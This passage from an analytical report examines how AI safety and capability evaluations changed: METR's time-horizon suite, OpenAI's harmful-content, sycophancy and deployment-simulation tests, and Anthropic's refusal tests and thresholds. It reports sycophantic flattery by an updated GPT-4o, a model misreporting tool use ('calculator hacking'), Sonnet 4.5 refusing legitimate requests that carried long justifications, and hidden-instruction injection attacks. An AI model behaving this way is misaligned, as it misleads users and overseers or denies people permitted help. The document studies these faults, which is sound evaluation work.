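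METR ran the same kind of test on each task, across the five models, and found a significant difference on only three tasks. With so few models, the test could detect only large differences on a single task, so this is weak evidence that the other tasks behaved identically. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes mostly to GPT-4o and o3.

It then ran the new tasks in both harnesses with three models. Together, the two experiments give those models a horizon for every combination, again in minutes:

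| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The harness made almost no difference on the new tasks, although METR reports no paired tests for this comparison. METR concluded that the changes in horizons came mainly from the new tasks and chance, and that the harness accounted for a fairly small share.

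That seems right on average, but the split is less clear for individual models. For o3, the total rise in the horizon was 27%. Changing the tasks first attributes +23% to the tasks and +3% to the harness. Changing the harness first attributes −17% to the harness and +53% to the tasks. The harness effect differs between the two sets of tasks, partly because results vary between runs, so no single figure describes the effect of either change.

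### How the trend changed

For seven of the 14 models that METR re-estimated, the horizons changed as follows:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
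| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

On the new suite, the estimated horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell and those of all the newer models rose. The estimated doubling time for the best models' horizon since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold, although the models themselves had not changed.

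Two models show how the new suite shortened the doubling time. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart. Under version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. Under version 1.1 it was 91 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. Had only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon changed, the doubling time would have been 167 days, so most of the difference comes from GPT-4. GPT-4's fall of less than two minutes had a larger effect than Claude Opus 4.5's rise of half an hour because the doubling time depends on the ratio between the two horizons.

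Fithian's result may help explain why the GPT-4 scores changed so much. Both models had horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a small change in success rate can correspond to a large change in task length. In METR's formula, if success at the old horizon falls from 50% to 45% and the slope β stays the same, the horizon drops by 18% when β is 1 and by 33% when β is 0.5.

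The long-run trend, from 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of 196 days both before and after the change. METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. The two trends therefore match partly because they share three early data points. GPT-4 also lies nearer the middle of the longer period, so lowering its score changes the trend's slope less than its straightness. METR found that a straight line fitted the combined trend slightly less well.

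The blog post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI, and put current growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. The speed-up was only partly due to the new tasks, since version 1.0 already showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. The change of test shortened the doubling time to 89 days, which made an existing acceleration look larger.

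METR explained that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It acknowledged that this was a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

### Why the confidence intervals were a weak check

METR reported that the new horizons generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. The only exception among the seven models in the table was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes was below the old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The new doubling time of 131 days was also just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days.

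This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, as METR pointed out for the doubling time. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals show how far an estimate might have moved if METR had used an entirely different set of tasks. But version 1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, some in altered form. If the original tasks happened to favor a certain model, most of that advantage would remain in version 1.1, so the two estimates should agree much more closely than two independent ones would.

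The standard error of the difference between two estimates depends on the correlation r between their errors:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If we treat METR's ranges as ordinary 95% intervals, the two doubling times have standard errors of about 21 and 14 days. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the standard error of their difference is 25 days, and a gap of 34 days is unremarkable. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 13 days, and the same gap is more than two and a half standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. METR doesn't report the correlation, so 0.8 is only an illustration. METR also fitted the two trends to somewhat different sets of models, which adds another source of disagreement.

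A better check would be to resample the shared tasks for both versions together, recalculate both trends each time and record the difference between them. The range of those differences would show directly whether the new tasks had changed the trend.

A later reanalysis suggests that the choice of tasks affects the trend more than errors in the human completion times do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of those times in several ways. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, compared with 21% when METR changed its tasks. Individual horizons were much less stable. For example, counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every task length by the same amount does not change the doubling time, but using more skilled people on the harder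 tasks would, and the reanalysis could not test whether METR had done so.

### The models METR could not re-run

METR did not re-estimate 19 of the 33 models. Some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software through which models use tools. Others were far behind the best models when they came out and were unlikely to affect the trend. METR also describes its capacity as limited, which may have been another reason, since a full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one or two weeks.

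METR ran two anchor models from OpenAI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in Vivaria, its old harness, before the models went out of service. It never ran them on those tasks in Inspect, the new harness, so its "version 1.1" estimates for these two models combine the new tasks with the old harness. The change of harness therefore cannot explain the 35% fall in that GPT-4 version's time horizon.

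The estimated effect on the trend depends heavily on these old models. Linear linking on the logarithms of the seven pairs of horizons gives a slope of 1.27. Stretching the scale by that factor would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 130, almost exactly what METR found with its larger set of models. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope is only 1.06 and the doubling time would fall to 156 days. If METR had lost access to both versions before running them on the new tasks, the results from its remaining anchor models would have suggested that the new tasks barely affected the trend.

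### What was public and how METR decided

METR introduced the method in March 2025 and published version 1.0 estimates for more models during the year, including Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19. In January 2026 it released the version 1.1 estimates, the comparison with version 1.0 and the data for both, and made version 1.1 its current series. The exercise resembled a shadow test in that version 1.0 remained the published version until METR switched. Outsiders could check the comparison afterwards but could not comment on it before METR decided to switch.

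METR's announcement doesn't mention a decision rule written in advance. METR judged that the new suite was better overall and worth a slight change in what the test measured. The narrower intervals and the corrections to faulty tasks support that judgement. But without a stated rule, it is unclear how large a shift in the trend would have led METR to revise the suite or start a separate series. A rule could have set a limit on that shift, or required a minimum number of long tasks with measured human times, a requirement the new suite might have failed.

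### After the switch

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. Weak models' horizons tended to be understated. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, which would tend to lengthen the doubling time again. The January figures all predate the correction. The overlap run was poorly suited to catching the error because METR used the same fitting procedure for both versions of the suite.

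The new suite was also becoming too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could solve some of the hardest tasks, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the results gave little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

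Analytical choices that matter little for weaker models then began to change the estimate. When METR's analyst pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the improved results made the fitted curve steeper and it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few research tasks among them. Using the same slope for every model gave about 8 hours, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. All these figures are within the published interval, but their spread shows that the 12-hour estimate was a weak basis for a precise threshold.

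On May 8, less than four months after the switch, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Doubling the number of long tasks had made the estimates more precise. But METR estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every 89 to 131 days, so the added tasks could not keep the test useful for long.

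METR released a newer version of its plot than version 1.1 in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR's accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers public models' abilities in AI research.

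Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Adding these tasks is a bigger change than the one in January, which mostly added more tasks of the same kind. If models improve at different rates on coding and judgement, a single time horizon covering both would depend on how many tasks of each kind METR included, so separate series would be easier to interpret.

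## OpenAI's harmful-content tests and its late test for sycophancy

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI replaced its test for whether its models produce harmful content. For three weeks it published results from both the old and new tests, so outsiders can compare them. A few months earlier, it had released a version of GPT-4o that was strongly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. None of OpenAI's launch tests had measured sycophancy.

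### The old test and the new one

The old test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, consists of requests for things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or advice on committing crimes. The new test, the Production Benchmarks, covers much the same categories but uses conversations modelled on real ones, in which the user and the model have already exchanged several messages.

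AI graders mark both tests. The score, which OpenAI calls not_unsafe, is the share of responses that don't break the relevant policy. A refusal passes, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI also reported on unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI's descriptions of the two tests don't include an error rate for the graders.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 17, 2025) introduced the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI announced in the card that it planned to stop publishing results from the old test, which had saturated, so it had settled on the new test before publishing any comparison. Because it also published the new results immediately, this was an overlap run but not a shadow test.

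The card covers ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites to carry out tasks. OpenAI found that it performed as well as an earlier model, o3, on the old test. On the new test, it scored higher than o3 in all 11 categories, by 14.5 points on threatening hate speech but by less than a point on personal data.

### Four models on both tests

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 5, 2025) allows a fuller comparison, with scores on both tests for two new models with downloadable weights and two existing models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The averages here weight each category equally.

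| Model | Old test, average | New test, average | Violent crime, old test | Violent crime, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 88.2% | 100% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 63.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 82.6% | 100% | 84.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 84.8% | 100% | 74.4% |

GPT-4o is second on the old test and last on the new one, while gpt-oss-20b moves from last to second. No conversion that keeps the models in the same order can therefore turn the old scores into the new ones. But only 1.4 points separate the four models on the old test, so their order there may be mostly due to chance.

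The results on violent crime are stronger evidence that the new test finds something the old one missed. All four models had perfect scores on the old test, but on the new one GPT-4o was 18 points behind gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations, but even with only 100 per model, that gap would be about three standard errors. GPT-4o also scored perfectly on self-harm in the old test, but only 73.5% on self-harm instructions in the new one.

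The two tests' results agree more closely on sexual content. In the category for sexual content involving minors, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o both scored 100% on the old test and had the highest scores on the new one, at 96.7% and 93.9%. The other two models scored 97–99% on the old test and about 86% on the new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025) shows what the new test added to a release decision. On that test, gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced GPT-4o, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, but significantly better on both violent and non-violent crime. In its comments on the old test, OpenAI mentioned only two small differences between other models, neither statistically significant.

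OpenAI's researchers read the responses on sexual exploitation and judged them to be low-severity violations of the policy. The company released the model and promised improvements in both weaker categories. It did not say what score, if any, would have delayed the release.

### Why the older model looks worse

When OpenAI introduced the new test, it described the conversations as representative of real use. In later cards, it said it had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. This makes the test harder, but it can also make an older model look worse than it is when compared with its successor.

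Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 100 of the same 1,000 conversations. They are equally safe, but they fail in partly different places:

| | Old model fails | Old model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| New model passes | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who knows only the old model's results builds a test from its 100 failures. The old model scores 0% on this test and the new model scores 60%. The test excludes the 60 conversations that only the new model fails. Adding 100 randomly chosen conversations would only narrow the gap, to about 45% for the old model and 75% for the new one.

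A model's responses also vary from one attempt to the next, so the old model would pass some of the selected conversations if it tried them again. Scoring fresh responses therefore removes the part of the gap that comes from bad luck, but not the part that comes from the old model's lasting weaknesses.

OpenAI warns that error rates on the test are not typical of ordinary use. This warning applies to how low the scores are, but doesn't address comparisons between models. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model when OpenAI built the test, so the test may overrepresent its failures, which could partly explain its fall to last place. OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures it used. The same bias could have inflated gpt-5-main's gains on crime, but it can't explain the drops on hate speech and sexual exploitation, which are in the opposite direction.

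Evaluators can avoid the problem by sampling ordinary conversations at random. They can also select conversations that a third model failed and leave that model out of the comparison, although this works less well if the third model is closely related to one of the models being compared.

### The missing test for sycophancy

A new test can also cover behaviour that existing tests don't measure. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports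 that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before releasing the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The update did well on automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

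OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related behaviour, such as mirroring users and encouraging emotional reliance. If OpenAI had run even a rough sycophancy test beside its launch tests, it could have compared the update's score with those of earlier versions of GPT-4o. A worse score could have supported the testers' impression, although a strict shadow test could not have blocked the release. Nobody can know whether a test from that time would have detected the change.

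On May 2, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and three months later it published results for GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, gpt-5-main had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model could have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic. An early trial with real users is some evidence against this, since sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

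Tests for related harms took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October 27, introduced one set of conversations for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and another for mental health, which covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran the new tests on ChatGPT's default model from August 15 and on the version that replaced it on October 3:

| New test | August model | October model |
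|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August model had therefore been in use for seven weeks before its replacement, with weaknesses that the tests available at its launch could not detect. This is a drawback of delay, but the scores don't measure how many users it affected. OpenAI had chosen test cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model's scores are probably biased downwards.

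Failures fell by 90% on the mental health test and by 95% on the emotional reliance test. In its summary of the October update, OpenAI reported a smaller reduction, 65–80%, in responses that fell short of its standards. The gap is consistent with selection bias, although the two sets of figures may cover different kinds of responses.

In November, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard safety checks. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports their results alongside early measurements from trials with real users. Instant is the faster of the two models, and the addendum's table compares each with the model it replaced.

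| Model and behaviour | Score on the new test | Early trial with users |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 94.4% → 88.3% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 98.6% → 94.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 46.6% → 68.4% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 81.2% → 78.5% | Better, high confidence |

The test and the trial agree in direction in only two of the four rows. OpenAI was most confident about the trial result in the last row, which contradicts the test. The two methods measure different things. The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad responses from earlier models. The trials cover ordinary use, where harmful responses are so rare that a small trial finds few of them.

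Similarly, in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test of responses to self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in trials with users.

By then OpenAI had changed the form of these tests. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which an AI plays a difficult user and adapts to the model's answers. OpenAI introduced them early in 2026, partly because its earlier tests had saturated in some areas. By May the new mental health test had saturated too, with the three most recent Instant models all scoring at least 99.9%.

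### Scores that changed between cards

OpenAI kept changing the details of its new tests after it had adopted them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the earlier cards include several models more than once, and their scores often differ:

| Model and category | Earlier card | Later card |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, threatening hate speech | 79.5% (August 5, 2025) | 72.4% (August 7, 2025) |
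| August GPT-5 Instant, emotional reliance | 50.7% (October 2025) | 68.8% (November 2025) |
| August GPT-5 Instant, mental health | 27.3% (October 2025) | 25.1% (November 2025) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, graphic violence | 93.8% (November 2025) | 84.4% (May 2026) |

The change in emotional reliance shrinks the improvement between the August and October models from 47 points to about 30. OpenAI had warned that the October tests might change. It said it had only renamed the graphic violence category, but the same model's score there fell by 9 points. Updates to the model or the grader, or chance, could explain the drop.

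In its August 2026 card, OpenAI advised readers generally not to compare scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It therefore retests earlier models for each new card. This makes comparisons within a card much safer, but the cards don't form a continuous series.

By May 2026, OpenAI was also checking for chance differences with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the conversations on which one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally safe, each should account for about half of those failures. With b failures by one model alone and c by the other alone, where b is the larger number:

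p = 2 × P(X ≥ b), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses

If the new model alone fails 15 conversations and the old model alone fails 5, p is 0.04, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

GPT-5.5 Instant scored significantly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on graphic violence (70.3%, down from 86.7%) and sexual content (80.6%, down from 85.7%). Its hate speech score fell more than its sexual content score, from 90.4% to 82.7%, but OpenAI did not find that drop significant. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to whether it is real. The McNemar test does not correct for selection bias, because it only compares the models on the conversations already chosen.

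### Checking the tests against real use

Evaluators can judge both an old test and its possible replacement by comparing each test's results with what models do after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for four of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They built a new test, Deployment Simulation, from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

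The researchers took a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next response. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

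OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with the Production Benchmarks, which it calls Challenging Prompts. According to the paper, OpenAI uses these benchmarks for its system cards and launch decisions. They were the candidate replacement in 2025 and had become the established test by the time of this study. The study did not include the retired Standard evaluation, so it can't show whether the 2025 switch improved OpenAI's predictions.

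For nine categories of harmful content, both tests predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. This gave 27 comparisons:

| Size of the real change | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Production Benchmarks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better than the Production Benchmarks on large changes, which matter most for a release. On small changes, neither test was much better than chance. The simulation correctly predicted five large changes that the Production Benchmarks got wrong, and the benchmarks got none right that the simulation missed. McNemar's test gives p = 0.06, so the advantage is likely but not certain, especially as the same categories recur for each new model.

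Saturation caused three of the Production Benchmarks' six errors on large changes. No model failed any of the extremism conversations, so the test predicted no change each time. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. At a rate of 0.8, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain only one or two with extremist content.

The comparisons also provide a rough check for selection bias, which, if strong, would tend to make newer models look too safe on the Production Benchmarks. Excluding extremism, the benchmarks got the direction of change wrong eight times, and only three of those errors favoured the newer model. The bias may have faded because OpenAI drew many of the conversations from failures of models older than GPT-5.

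Scores on difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often something happens. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the test's harassment conversations but broke the harassment policy in only 0.06% of real responses. To turn test scores into expected real rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

They had only three earlier models for estimating the two unknowns, α and β. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test's conversations about non-violent crime, and the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation had predicted 12.0.

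The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and their statistical tests before its release, which is close to the written rule a shadow test needs. They predicted that the simulation would beat both the converted Production Benchmarks scores and an assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

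| Version of the forecasts | p-value against Production Benchmarks | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Improved simulation, results still unseen | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Some evidence therefore suggests that the simulation predicts better than the Production Benchmarks, though the researchers don't treat the final figure as confirmation. None shows that it predicts better than simply assuming that rates won't change from one model to the next. That assumption is hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, but it fails when behaviour changes. For example, the rate at which the model misreported what its tools had done rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation predicted 198.

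The simulation's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real ChatGPT.

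Real use is an imperfect standard too. The same AI graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so any kind of harm a grader missed would be missing from both. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Rates often varied more from week to week for one model than between a model and its successor, so the result depends partly on when the researchers measured the rates.

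OpenAI had already published some of the simulation's forecasts beside the Production Benchmarks in March 2026, in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 63 per 100,000. OpenAI used these forecasts mainly to check for serious deterioration. This gave them a small part in the release decision, so they were not a strict shadow test.

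OpenAI plans to use the simulation more while keeping its tests with difficult prompts. Its experiments couldn't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure could be far rarer than that. Keeping both kinds of test is reasonable because they measure different things.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation without OpenAI's data. When the researchers used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They could still tell, 64% of the time, which of two models would behave better in a given category.

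The simulation may also help with the problem sycophancy exposed, that evaluators can't score behaviour they haven't thought to test. An automated audit searches the simulated responses for new faults as well as counting known ones. Applied to GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before the release. That is the only new fault in ChatGPT that the audit could have found so far, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

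## Anthropic's harder safety tests and reworded research threshold

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of harmful requests were nearly saturated, as OpenAI's had been. Anthropic built harder tests and ran them alongside the old ones on four models. Between April and July, it also reworded two capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Rewording a threshold can change whether a model reaches it, even if every test score stays the same.

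### Four models on the old and harder tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two older tests, both of which use single prompts rather than conversations. One measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and the other measures how often it refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran the tests' 6,000 handwritten prompts in seven languages.

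For the harder versions, Anthropic generated 140,000 English prompts, half harmful and half harmless. It made the purpose of the harmful requests less obvious and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones, such as a student's account of the thesis behind the question.

These are the shares of harmful requests that each model answered safely:

| Model | Old test, all languages | Old test, English | Harder test, English |
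|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |

The new test was only slightly harder than the old one. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it, because the old test includes languages in which that model did worse. In English, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.88 points on both tests, so the new prompts didn't separate the models any better. Anthropic concluded that models remain strong even when users disguise their intent. That may be true of this kind of disguise, but the test was close to saturated from the start.

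The harmless requests gave a very different result. Here the figures are refusals, so lower is better:

| Model | Old test, all languages | Old test, English | Harder test, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused the fewest requests on the old test and the most on the harder one. Chance can't explain this reversal, because Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.6 by 0.59 points on the old test, with margins of error below 0.1, and trailed it by more than 8 points on the harder test. OpenAI's models also changed places between tests, but their old scores were so close that their order meant little.

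Anthropic read the responses to find out why and found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as a sign of deceit. When a medical student described an upcoming presentation at length and asked about symptoms of chemical exposure, Sonnet 4.5 declined and listed the details it had treated as suspicious, while Opus 4.6 answered the question. Someone using the old scores to choose the least overcautious model would have picked Sonnet 4.5, the worst choice for users who explain their reasons for asking.

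The tests differed in more than difficulty, though. The harder one was only in English, and it left out high-yield explosives, a subject Anthropic had just added to the old test but not yet to the harder one. Opus 4.6 is more cautious about explosives than about other subjects, and Anthropic thinks these two differences probably explain why the model did better on the harder test. Counting only the English prompts in the old test lowers the model's refusal rate from 0.68% to 0.37%, about half of the total fall, and explosives may account for much of the rest. Running the old test without the explosives prompts would have shown how much.

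With so many prompts, tiny differences become statistically significant. Opus 4.5 scored 0.10 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on the harder harmful requests, a difference of about 70 responses in 70,000. Anthropic reported the difference as significant but found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the responses. The prompts also include several versions of the same request, which provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated requests.

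This was an overlap run rather than a shadow test, because Anthropic published the new scores immediately. The company called the harder tests experimental and expected to change them, but set no conditions for adopting them.

### Which tests survived

By May, the harder tests no longer had their own section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has one section on single harmful requests, one on single harmless requests and one on longer conversations. That layout is consistent with either dropping the harder prompts or merging them into the main tests, a difference that matters when comparing scores. Opus 4.8 responded safely to 97.98% of single harmful requests through the API, the service that developers use to build on Claude, compared with 99.64% for Opus 4.6 in February. The failure rate rose more than fivefold, but a change in the prompts could have caused the rise.

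Like OpenAI, Anthropic retests earlier models for each new card. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it added Hindi and explosives to the old tests and ran the three earlier models on the enlarged set too, so all four scores in that card come from the same prompts. Anthropic warns that the earlier models' scores differ from those in their original cards.

Adding the gap between models A and B in one card to the gap between B and C in the next gives a valid comparison of A and C only if the gaps stay the same when the test changes. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on harmless requests changed sign when the test changed.

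The setting a card reports can also change which model ranks higher. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub how often two models acknowledge opposing political views. Through the API, with no added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so slightly less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%). On claude.ai, where both models follow Anthropic's standing instructions, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%).

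In October 2026, Anthropic still used single-prompt tests alongside longer conversations, which distinguish the models better. On questions about elections, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests. It refused one of 300 legitimate requests, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. In the longer conversations, an AI plays the user and keeps pushing the model to break the rules. Through the API, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 99% of these conversations, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5.

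Re-running old models doesn't remove every bias. In one of Anthropic's security tests, an automated attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. On coding tasks, the attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. But the attacker's developers had trained it against earlier Claude models. That training, like OpenAI's practice of building tests from its existing models' failures, probably makes the older model look worse by comparison, although a gap this large is unlikely to be mostly bias.

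### When the evidence for a threshold runs out

Anthropic's capability thresholds are described in words, so the formulas for converting a score from one test to another don't apply to them. In February 2026, the threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic used a set of benchmark tasks to rule this out, since a model that scored low enough was clearly below the threshold.

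Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for ruling the threshold out, so the tests could no longer show that the model was below it. The scores didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold either, because success on short tasks is weak evidence of the ability to do months of research. Anthropic turned to its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

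METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from the same month and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

Anthropic had already reduced how much depended on this judgement. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Each report would meet the standard required for models above the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, at least where the extra precautions are practical.

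### The reworded threshold for biological weapons

The Opus 4.8 card describes a revision to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, not the one for AI research. Anthropic considers the revision a clarification. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new wording, from May 2026, the model must be able to replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team could manage without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

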